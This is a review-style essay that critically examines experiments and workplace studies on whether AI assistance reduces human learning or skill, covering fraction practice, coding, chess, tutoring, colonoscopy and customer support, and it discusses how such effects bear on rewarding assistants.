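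Because participants chose how to use the assistant, the results can't establish that asking for answers does harm or that asking for hints is safe. Liu and colleagues say that the differences between these groups are "not necessarily causal". People who ignored the assistant did the practice problems unaided, just as the control group did, yet they solved 89% of the test problems, compared with the control group's 77%. AI use can't explain that advantage. More likely, people who are good at fractions or keen to work on them tend to decline help. People who are less able or less keen would then be more common among those who asked for answers, and that group would have scored lower anyway.

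Liu and colleagues found no significant differences in how these groups had performed on the opening problems. However, those problems had one step each, and two of the three test problems had more. Someone who can solve $\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{2}$ may still be unable to solve $(\frac{3}{4} - \frac{1}{2}) \times (\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{4})$. It is also hard to predict from three easy problems who will still be making an effort ten minutes later. To find out whether hints are safer, researchers have to randomly assign people to an assistant that gives hints or one that gives answers, as Bastani and colleagues did with high-school students.

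### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short pieces of code with Trio. One was a timer that prints every second while other functions run, and the other fetched records and handled missing ones. Half of the programmers had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which could see their code and write the full solution on request. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI on finding bugs, reading code and understanding Trio's concepts.

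Anthropic, which develops the assistant Claude and employs Tamkin, reports average quiz scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap is 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). The paper gives a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15% of the total. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, all 26 people in the AI group completed both tasks, while four in the control group ran out of time.

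The quiz gap was widest on questions about finding bugs. The median programmer ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned by resolving its errors. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the number of errors independently of the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

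| How people used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
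| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The scores vary widely, but the top score comes from two people. Anthropic states that this part of the analysis does not establish a causal link. The people who kept sending their code back for repairs were the slowest and scored lowest, but one would also expect that if they found Trio hardest. The largest group, those who asked only about concepts, did about as well as programmers without an assistant.

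In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues also asked participants not to use outside tools, and people who ignored the request could have shifted the results in either direction. In Shen and Tamkin's last pilot, with 20 people, the quiz gap was 1.7 standard deviations, but several control participants had lost time to Python syntax problems unrelated to Trio. After they added syntax hints, the gap in the main study was less than half as large. Some of that drop may be chance, since small pilots often overestimate effects. But Liu and colleagues' estimate also fell by more than half after they fixed their design, which is a reason to be wary of the larger figures.

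### How much the assistant gives away

The assistants in these experiments could do the whole task. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, varied how much the help revealed. Participants had to work out the order of six objects from logical clues. They worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with help available to two of the three groups, then alone again for about 8 minutes. The help came from a simulated AI that was always right. It revealed the position of one object to one group and of three objects to the other, and people could use it once per puzzle. A solved puzzle earned 1 point, or 0.8 if the person had asked for help, and good performance earned a bonus of up to $3.50.

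The analysis covers 132 people, and its main measure is the number of objects placed correctly per minute. While help was available, the one-object group did no better than the group without AI. Afterwards it did worse. The evidence for this is weak for the group as a whole (p = 0.08) and stronger for people who had started below the median (p < 0.05). Wu, Yao and colleagues conjecture that learning one position, which the clues sometimes already gave away, interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much simpler. The three-object group did somewhat better than the group without AI while it had help (p < 0.10) and, on average, no worse afterwards.

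That average may combine different effects on initially stronger and weaker participants. In the last phase, people in the three-object group who had started above the median placed 5.19 objects per minute, and those who had started below it placed 2.63. Without AI, the corresponding figures were 4.82 and 3.36. So the more informative assistant seems to have hurt the initially weaker participants and may have helped the stronger ones a little. The weaker participants also asked for help on more puzzles (37% against 22%) and worked alone for less of the time.

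This result would be important if it held up, because the people who lost would be the ones who relied on the assistant most. But each of the four averages comes from only about 20 people. The p-values, below 0.01 with AI and 0.06 without, are for the gap between stronger and weaker people within each group. They do not test whether that gap is larger with AI.

Wu, Yao and colleagues also compared heavy users, who asked for help on more than 40% of puzzles, with people who never asked and had started out about as fast and accurate. In the last phase, the heavy users placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly and took 116 seconds per puzzle, while their matches placed 4.99 and took 78 seconds. Light users did about as well as their matches. Use of help was not randomised, and even among people matched on early performance, someone who fails to find a good strategy during the 20 minutes will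 probably ask for more help and also do worse later. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment that randomised the price of help instead. People offered cheap help improved less than people without AI, though the evidence was again weak (p < 0.10, one-sided).

### From a few minutes to lasting loss

Skill atrophy is the loss of an existing ability through lack of practice. None of these experiments could have detected it. Shen and Tamkin at one point call their result an "erosion" of understanding, but their participants had never used Trio, so they had no understanding of it to lose and only learned less than they might have. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) distinguish failing to gain a skill ("never-skilling") from losing one ("deskilling") in *When AI performs, what remains?*, a review of research on generative AI and human skills.

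The gap on fractions could arise because the control group, which was practising and being corrected after each mistake, improved or warmed up while the other group didn't. Fractions look like a better test of atrophy because most adults have learned them, but having an assistant multiply fractions for ten minutes doesn't make people forget how to do it.

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, makes this distinction precise in a proposal for testing AI fact-checking tools. In simplified notation, let $Y(c, \tau)$ be a person's unaided score at a time $\tau$ after practising under condition $c$. The effect of having practised with AI is then

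$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y(\mathrm{AI}, \tau) - Y(k, \tau)\big]$$

where $k$ is whatever the comparison group did instead. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, $\tau$ is practically zero and $k$ is practice without AI. A negative result means that the AI group came out of the session less able or less willing to do the problems than people who had practised. It doesn't mean that the session left them worse than they were before. To show harm compared with not practising at all, researchers would need a third group that spent the same time on something unrelated. To show a decline, they would need equally hard tests before and after. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the answer-seekers' solve rate fell by 0.10 between the opening problems and the test, but the test was harder.

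Trattner also wants the final test to use new items. One of Liu and colleagues' three fraction problems, $(\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{4}) \times \frac{3}{5}$, had already appeared during practice, and the sum in its brackets also appears in another test problem. People in the control group had either solved the repeated problem or seen its solution, so part of their advantage may come from remembering one sum.

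Riva and colleagues note that a drop straight after withdrawal may also reflect motivation or adjustment to the abrupt change in conditions. The AI group had just spent several minutes getting answers in seconds and suddenly had to work by hand, which the control group had been doing all along. Removing the control group's sidebar only partly balances this, because the sidebar held three worked examples, while the assistant could solve every problem.

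The instructions in the second and third experiments also encouraged only the control group to take their time, and in the second they encouraged that group to use pen and paper. Someone who already has pen and paper on the desk will find the last three fraction problems easier, whatever their skill.

Low stakes make these effects harder to interpret. In the second experiment, about half of the gap in solve rates came from problems the AI group skipped rather than got wrong. Participants received a flat fee, so they had little reason to keep trying, though they might have done so in an exam or at work. Shen and Tamkin's programmers also received a flat $150 and instructions to finish as fast as they could, so they had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needs it for a job. But much everyday use of assistants is also low-stakes. If people stop trying when little depends on the result,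 they may still lose a lot of practice over a year.

The biggest gap in the evidence is how the effects change over time. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the impairment lasts for hours or days, or whether daily use would make it accumulate or fade. The older experiments on practice showed that the ranking of two groups can reverse within days, and some AI studies that test people after a delay find benefits. In *Coach not crutch* (2025), people who practised writing with an AI tool improved more on a test one day later than people who practised without it, even though they put in less effort. In another of its experiments, people who only saw an AI-written cover letter did as well as those who had practised with the tool. Riva and colleagues also cite an experiment in which undergraduates allowed to use ordinary AI tools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on unaided tests,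 and the gains persisted a week later.

The results may differ partly because the tasks do. A reader can imitate a good cover letter, while the answer "11/20" doesn't show how to multiply fractions. This explanation is a guess, but the conflicting results rule out the claim that people always become less able when an assistant does the work for them.

One-sitting experiments bear on the learning term in Huang and Vishnoi's skill equation, but they also leave out the estimate a long-run forecast needs most, which is how fast a skill erodes with disuse. Multiplying a six-point gap by the number of sessions in a year would therefore be meaningless.

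### If aided performance is the only reward

The experiments are more informative about scoring. In Liu and colleagues' studies, the AI group did better on the practice problems but worse on the test a few minutes later. A reward computed from the practice problems alone would therefore rank the AI sessions first, even though they would rank last on the test. This matters even if no skill faded, because missed learning also harms the user.

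Satisfaction ratings may not reveal that users learned less. Both of Shen and Tamkin's groups reported high enjoyment, and the AI group found the task easier. The control group reported learning more, so asking participants about their learning would have given some indication of the difference. In the logic-puzzle study by Wu, Yao and colleagues, asking might have been misleading. With the more informative assistant, the initially weaker participants were more convinced than the stronger ones that they had "found a strategy", although they performed far worse.

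However, training selects among different ways of assisting, whereas Liu and colleagues and Shen and Tamkin each compared only one assistant with no assistant. To show that an aided-performance reward selects the wrong behaviour, an experiment needs to compare at least two assistants and find that the one with the higher score during the session leaves people less able after it. Of the experiments described in detail here, only the one by Wu, Yao and colleagues randomised how much the assistant revealed, and on average it found no such reversal. The assistant that revealed three positions was more useful during the session and did not measurably harm later performance, while the less informative one was less useful and did measurably harm it. An aided-performance reward would have favoured the better of the two, except perhaps for the weaker participants.

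This result is also evidence against rewarding an assistant just for giving less away. An assistant that reveals one position instead of three helps less, but it still doesn't explain how to solve the puzzle. A developer who wants an assistant to teach would have to reward something closer to teaching, or measure what the user can do afterwards.

Such a measurement is practical, since three unaided problems take only a few minutes. But it would miss part of the terminal value, because the skip rate is only a rough measure of how inclined a user is to delegate. Giving up when no help is available is a different choice from handing over a problem one could have solved. None of these three teams gave the assistant back after the test to see who would use it for the next problem.

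## Experiments in classrooms, tutoring and over several weeks

Several experiments in schools and clubs compare two assistants that help in different ways. This is closer to the choice a developer faces than comparing an assistant with no assistant. Some of these experiments also last for weeks, long enough to see whether people rely on the help more over time.

### An open chatbot and a guided tutor

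The best-known of these experiments took place in a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, worked with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms. The experiment lasted four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each session, students first practised maths problems with their notes and textbook. One group had only these, a second also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and a third also had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with more careful instructions. The researchers gave GPT Tutor teachers' advice on common mistakes and how to respond to them, and told it to offer hints "without directly giving them the answer" (quoted in Edutopia). Everyone then took an exam without notes,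 textbook or AI.

Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base than without AI, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the group without AI, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper by Bastani and colleagues, reports that students often asked GPT Base for solutions and copied them, but used GPT Tutor more to get help or check their own attempts. The students who copied didn't think they had learned any less.

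The effects look larger as percentages because the group without AI scored low. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT Base added 0.137 to practice scores and GPT Tutor added 0.361, while the exam loss was 0.054, or about five marks in a hundred. Students took the exam only minutes after practice, on problems paired with the practice problems, so it is weak evidence of what they would remember a week later.

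The exam loss is also less certain than the practice gains. Bastani and colleagues assigned whole classrooms to the three groups, and students in one classroom share a teacher and other conditions, so the data contain less information than the number of students suggests. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 44 classrooms in the main analysis, of which 13 had GPT Base. The original method gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the exam loss. Methods designed for small numbers of classrooms give about 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.124 to a gain of 0.015. Without the adjustment for teachers, the estimated loss shrinks to 0.020. Six of the 13 GPT Base classrooms had a teacher with no class in another group, which makes it hard to separate the teacher's effect from the chatbot's. A loss is still the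 best guess, but this experiment doesn't firmly establish one.

A reward based on practice scores would have favored the better of these two assistants, since GPT Tutor did much better in practice and no worse on the exam. But it would have greatly overstated how much students learned from GPT Tutor. The estimated exam effect was −0.004, and according to the reanalysis, a gain of more than 0.033 is unlikely. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, similarly found in a study of 148 students learning to write mathematical proofs that an AI tutor significantly improved homework but had no significant effect on exam results.

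### Help on demand in chess training

Stefanos Poulidis of the business school INSEAD, working with Hamsa and Osbert Bastani, did find two assistants whose ranking during practice was reversed afterwards. More than 200 chess-club students trained for 12 weeks on an app, playing against a chess program set to their level. According to the project's web page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the app alerted everyone when a position contained an especially good move, without revealing it. After the player moved, the app either confirmed that they had found it or showed and explained what they had missed. One randomly chosen group could also press a button at any time to see the best move.

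The players with the button did better in training games, but they improved less on tests without help. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that they had improved by 30% after 12 weeks, compared with 64% for the others. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that a gap remained on follow-up tests weeks after the training.

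Rewarding aided performance would therefore have favored the assistant with the button. Averaging the aided scores over all 12 weeks would probably not have corrected this mistake, because the players without the button started behind in training games and only gradually caught up. Basing the reward on a longer period helps only if it also includes unaided performance.

Players relied on the button more as the programme went on, pressing it about five times per game in the first week and 11 times in the last, although they knew it was bad for them. One said in an interview that "using the option won't win me games against humans later on". Huang and Vishnoi's delegation equation predicts this increase, because people in their model delegate more for as long as the AI outperforms them, and a chess program almost always does. A skill test after the first game would have missed most of this.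 The group with the button also played 24% fewer training games, and many of its members said that pressing it made training less rewarding. Some of their shortfall may therefore come from practising less, in addition to any loss from practising with the answers at hand.

The experiment can't quite support INSEAD Knowledge's warning about letting people decide when to get help, because the button changed the kind of help as well as its timing. The button revealed a move before the player had tried to find one, which the alerts never did. To isolate the timing, the researchers would have had to reveal moves to both groups, on request in one and at moments chosen by the app in the other. They also had no group without AI, so players might have gained more or less than 30% from their regular coaching alone. Both groups improved, so the experiment shows slower learning rather than skill atrophy,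 the term INSEAD Knowledge uses.

Asking for help harmed learning most in positions that were difficult but within the player's reach, and made little difference in trivial or hopelessly hard ones. Strong players lost as much learning as beginners, while highly motivated players lost less. To protect learning, an assistant would need information about what its user can nearly do, which a single transcript may not contain.

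### Judging the news for four weeks

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, asked whether people learn to recognise fabricated news by discussing it with an AI. The 67 participants did sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks. In each session they judged four illustrated headlines on their own, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone.

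Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. On the new items afterwards, people's accuracy fell from session to session and was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Rani and colleagues conclude that AI help may damage people's ability to detect misinformation in the long run.

The judgments at the start of each session test that conclusion better, because two weeks had passed since the last chat. Accuracy on these judgments was 6.8 points lower after four weeks than at the beginning, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.127). Rani and colleagues think that the steeper fall after the chats came at least partly from short-term dependence or tiredness, and that people recovered somewhat between sessions.

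The study had no group without AI, so the chatbot may not have caused even the 15.3-point fall. People doing the same 40-minute task for the third time may pay less attention to the last few items. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10. The analysis follows the same 67 people throughout, so these losses can't by themselves produce a decline, but those who stayed may differ from those who left.

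In the same study, people did better on fabricated items after the chat when the chatbot had asked more guiding questions, with a correlation of 0.29. This doesn't necessarily mean that asking more of them would make an assistant better, because guiding questions had an even stronger correlation, 0.46, with accuracy before the chat. Perhaps people who were already good at the task gave the chatbot more to ask about.

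### When people do better afterwards

The writing experiments in *Coach not crutch*, by Benjamin Lira and colleagues, are the clearest case of AI help improving later unaided work. In one, 2,238 people rewrote a poor cover letter and had a short lesson on clear writing. Some then practised on another letter with an AI tool that rewrote it for them, some practised alone, and the rest did not practise. The AI tool raised the quality of the practice letters by about one standard deviation. On a new letter without the tool, the people who had used it scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than those who had practised alone.

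People who used the AI tool learned more while typing about a quarter as much, partly because practising alone was nearly useless. A day later, people who had practised alone scored no better than people who had not practised. Nobody had told them what was wrong with their letters, so the AI tool displaced very little learning, and it gave its users a good example. In the fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues, the control group saw the correct solution after each mistake, so the practice that AI users missed was more valuable.

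GPT-4o graded the letters on the same five writing principles that the tool applied, so some of the gain may come from copying the tool's style. The AI group's advantage was smaller when people read pairs of letters and chose the writer they would rather interview. They chose letters from the AI group 54% of the time, against 50% for letters by people who had practised alone. In another experiment with 2,997 people, Lira and colleagues found that practice with the tool also improved writing more than feedback from professional editors did.

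*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a similar result with ordinary ChatGPT. In the experiment, which Riva and colleagues cite in their review, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards than the others, who averaged 56%. Both groups studied for about the same time, but the AI group spent less of it writing and more reading and searching.

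Students in the AI group were also more likely to break the rules of that first test. Excluding those who admitted it cuts the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. A week later, nobody broke the rules and the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead, but the evidence for this smaller gain is weaker (p = 0.068).

### AI tutors and human tutors

In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human teaching on a much larger scale. They recruited 2,383 students to prepare for questions like those in the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools. Each student took a test, then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos. Afterward, each took another test with new questions.

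AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. The difference was 0.58 percentage points in favour of humans, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.18 points in favour of humans to 1.03 in favour of AI. This interval is well inside the margin of about 4 points that Northcutt and colleagues used to define equivalence. The results for the maths questions alone also met this standard, but those for the verbal questions did not. AI tutoring raised scores by 6.15 points compared with watching videos, or one and a half to two more correct answers out of 27.

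Some of those six points may come from spending an hour on GRE problems rather than from the tutoring. Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two, because they had no group that practised without a tutor. An earlier maths experiment with 274 people, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, included a group without help, which gained 1.85%. People who got hints from ChatGPT gained 17%, which suggests that good help can add something to practice. StudentBench also had no later test of what students retained.

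Northcutt and colleagues had expert tutors rate the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems, and scored the conversations for recognised teaching techniques. Some models that did badly on these measures still produced gains as large as a human tutor's. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that quick replies helped, because in the maths sessions faster replies were associated with more messages, more correct practice and larger gains. A language model that rates transcripts for good teaching, as in CollabLLM's reward, could miss factors like reply speed.

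### Which help goes with gain and which with loss

These results don't show that AI help generally makes people learn less. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 earlier studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on learning outcomes (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Those studies tested both ordinary chatbots and purpose-built tutors and compared them with very different alternatives, so the average can't predict the effect of a particular assistant.

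They also found six experiments that randomly steered people towards different ways of using the same AI tool. In four, steering people away from having the AI do the work increased learning by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. One of the four is the experiment by Bastani and colleagues, where the exam difference between GPT Tutor and GPT Base becomes uncertain after correction for the small number of classrooms (p = 0.14). In one of the other two experiments, students learned no more from a tutor designed to guide them than from ChatGPT. In the other, written advice got students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores.

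Contractor and Reyes looked for the same pattern in their own students' chats. The 9% of AI users who had ChatGPT do the work for them handed in essays rated 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, when they wrote without help, they scored slightly below the students who had not had AI. This reversal rests on perhaps half a dozen students, who had themselves chosen to use ChatGPT that way.

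The chess experiment is the best evidence that people lose out when an assistant gives them a solution they could have found themselves. In the cover-letter experiments, however, people learned from the finished letter, so a reward should not simply penalise finished answers. The results probably differ because of what a person would have gained by trying first. A chess player who searches for a move and then sees the right one learns from the comparison, while someone who rewrites a bad letter without feedback may just write another bad letter. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has tested it by varying both the help and the feedback within one task.

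### Compared with whom, and how much later

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues offer a general way to describe such after-effects. They call what a person carries away from using AI a "residual human state", which can include skill, beliefs, biases and the tendency to rely on help. Like Trattner, they define an after-effect as the gap, at a given delay, between people who used the AI and a comparison group, which could have practised alone, used another assistant or watched a video. They also follow that gap over time. Between the delays $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ it changes by

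$$\big[X_{\tau_2}(\Gamma) - X_{\tau_1}(\Gamma)\big] - \big[X_{\tau_2}(\Gamma^c) - X_{\tau_1}(\Gamma^c)\big]$$

where $X_\tau$ is a person's state at delay $\tau$, $\Gamma$ is a history with the AI and $\Gamma^c$ is the comparison group's history. An advantage can therefore shrink even if the people who used AI have not changed at all, because the comparison group has moved.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues show this with an experiment by Corbett and Tangen on 375 people who held strong misconceptions about psychology. Some discussed their misconception with an AI that corrected it, some read a textbook passage, and some had a neutral chat with an AI. All rated their belief from 0 to 100 before the session, straight after it, ten days later and two months later. The corrective AI's advantage over the neutral chat shrank by 15.8 points during the two months. Belief rose by 6.0 points in the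 corrected group and fell by 9.8 in the neutral group, although nobody had corrected the neutral group. About 62% of the shrinkage therefore came from the neutral group rather than from corrected people returning to their old beliefs. Under other assumptions about the people who dropped out, that share ranges from 39% to 64%. The AI's advantage over the textbook passage hardly changed, because belief rose again by similar amounts in both groups.

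| AI group compared with | Advantage straight afterwards | Advantage later |
|---|---|---|
| People who practised letters alone (*Coach not crutch*) | 0.38 standard deviations | 0.41 after a day |
| Students who studied without AI (Contractor and Reyes) | 0.28 standard deviations | 0.21 after a week |
| People who had a neutral chat (Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues) | 36.6 points | 20.8 after two months |
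| People who read a textbook passage (Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues) | 9.8 points | 8.2 after two months |

The choice of comparison also matters when designing a reward. Comparing assistants to unrelated videos, as in StudentBench, can make two assistants look good without showing which one to train.

The short delays between training and testing are the bigger gap in this evidence. Corbett and Tangen waited two months, but they measured a belief, which doesn't require practice the way a skill does. Of the skill tests, the chess follow-up came some weeks after training, and most of the others came within minutes or a day. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial of an AI maths tutor in British classrooms by Google and the education company Eedi, acknowledges the same limit. It calls its results "only a partial glimpse" of how learning develops, and recommends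 giving each student one kind of support throughout and following them for several months.

AI models change while long studies are under way, so an AI tutor may be out of date before the results are published. Northcutt and colleagues give this as a reason for testing only immediate gains. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that she and her co-authors chose chess partly because chess programs stay the same long enough to study.

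## Workplace records from before, during and after AI assistance

Hospitals and call centres routinely measure how well their staff work, so some have records from before staff had an AI tool, while they used it, and when it was off. These records cover real jobs over months or years. But people rarely get or lose the tool at random, so researchers have to make assumptions about how the same people would have worked otherwise.

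### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres installed an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a trial, they used it on some days and not on others.

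*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

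On AI days in the second period, the rate was 25.3%. This was lower than the doctors had achieved alone a few months earlier, though chance could explain the difference. Comparing only the two kinds of day would still show a 2.9-point gain from AI. If working with AI makes doctors less thorough on the other days, those days are a poor baseline. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of such systems for this reason. A training reward would have the same flaw if it measured how much better people do with the assistant than without it, because the reward would rise as their unaided performance fell. To detect this effect, researchers would have to randomise doctors rather than days, since every doctor works both with and without AI when days are randomised.

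### What else changed that winter

The fall in adenoma detection is an effect of AI only if the same doctors would have kept finding adenomas at about the old rate in the second period's patients if AI had not been introduced. All four centres introduced AI, so none can serve as a comparison.

The patients changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may not have been much busier, though, because the count covers only diagnostic examinations, which partly replaced screening. A more serious possibility is that the people from the waiting lists had fewer adenomas to find. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male. Adjusting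 for age and sex made almost no difference (the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 30% lower), but for more than a third of patients the records didn't include the reason for the examination. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the season may have mattered.

The low rate on AI days fits this explanation, since patients with fewer adenomas would lower both rates. It also fits a loss of skill that AI only partly makes up for.

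The fall was also very uneven, as the rates without AI show:

| | Before AI arrived | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| Centre 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| Centre 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| Centre 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |
| 14 male doctors | 25.2% | 22.4% | −2.9 |
| 5 female doctors | 37.5% | 22.4% | −15.1 |

The five women did about a quarter of the second period's examinations but account for roughly two thirds of the shortfall. With so few doctors, a change in the patients or habits of one or two could matter a lot. Budzyń and colleagues also mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low figures to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest. But regression alone should have raised the lowest rates, which also fell slightly.

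Even if AI caused the fall, skill atrophy seems an unlikely mechanism. The doctors still did 648 diagnostic examinations without AI in the second period, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the image less when AI was on. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may shift their attention from scanning each frame to other parts of the job, such as making sure they see the whole bowel surface. Three of the researchers who ran the study replied that they had meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

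### After the AI is gone

The closest thing to a replication is a study from Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI, and after its removal. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

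The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The odds ratio for the last phase against the first is 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval excludes a drop as large as the Polish estimate (an odds ratio of 0.69), but the Polish estimate is itself imprecise and the two studies counted different things.

For the seven less experienced doctors, the detection rates were 31.9% before AI assistance, 39.5% during it and 36.3% after it. More than half of the gain remained in the last phase, mostly because the better detectors did more of the examinations. If each doctor had repeated their own first-phase rate, the group's rate would still have been 35.8%. After accounting for who did each examination, Pedersen and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.03.

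This design assumes that nothing except AI changed the doctors' ability. That is plausible for the experienced group but not for the beginners, whose last phase came about 17 months after their first. Ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss of skill caused by AI. Some beginners also did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14.

Pedersen and colleagues think they may have found no loss because their doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors kept switching between working with and without it. If so, the effect fades once doctors stop using the tool. But AI hadn't improved the experienced Norwegians' detection in the first place, perhaps because they paid little attention to it. A less reassuring possibility, then, is that they kept their skills because they had mostly ignored the tool.

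A three-year study at a single centre in Japan suggests that doctors may learn from working with AI. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), it covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. Doctors who started with detection rates of at least 25% continued to improve in examinations without AI, while the others showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this the first robust evidence against deskilling, but notes that the study team included developers of the AI system. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors could also have improved for other reasons over three years.

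The detection rate may be misleading. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, notes that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without AI. The letter suggests that AI draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination was almost the same before and after AI was introduced, so the fall in the detection rate may have been less harmful than it appears.

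### Customer support during outages

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most of them worked in the Philippines. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave some of them an assistant built on an OpenAI language model. During each chat, the assistant suggested replies and links to technical documents, which workers could use, edit or ignore. Its developer had trained it on past chats, labeling the ones handled by the company's best performers.

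Workers got the assistant at different times, which allowed Brynjolfsson and colleagues to compare those who already had it with those who didn't have it yet. In their model, the number of problems that worker $i$ solves per hour in month $t$ is

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta\,\mathrm{AI}_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the worker's usual level, $\delta_t$ is anything that affects everyone in that month, and $X_{it}$ is how long the worker has been in the job. $\mathrm{AI}_{it}$ is 1 if the worker has the assistant and 0 otherwise, $\beta$ is the assistant's effect, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. The estimate of $\beta$ is 0.30 more problems per hour, a gain of 15%.

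This is a causal effect if workers who got the assistant early would otherwise have improved at the same pace as comparable workers without it. That is fairly plausible because only two people ran the compulsory training sessions, the company had a limited number of licences, and managers spread each team over several sessions so that customers wouldn't have to wait. But managers chose who went when, and the workers who eventually got the assistant were already more productive before they had it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis using the date on which the first person in each team got access, and also looked at 22 workers the company had picked at random for a pilot. In both checks, the gains were at least about as large.

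The 15% figure measures performance with the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, to find out what workers could do alone. One outage began when an engineer's load test crashed the system. Nobody had planned it around the workers' abilities, so it resembles an unannounced withdrawal test. Workers' chats during outages were about 15% to 25% shorter than before they had the assistant. The chats should have been longer if workers had come to rely on the suggestions and lost their own ability.

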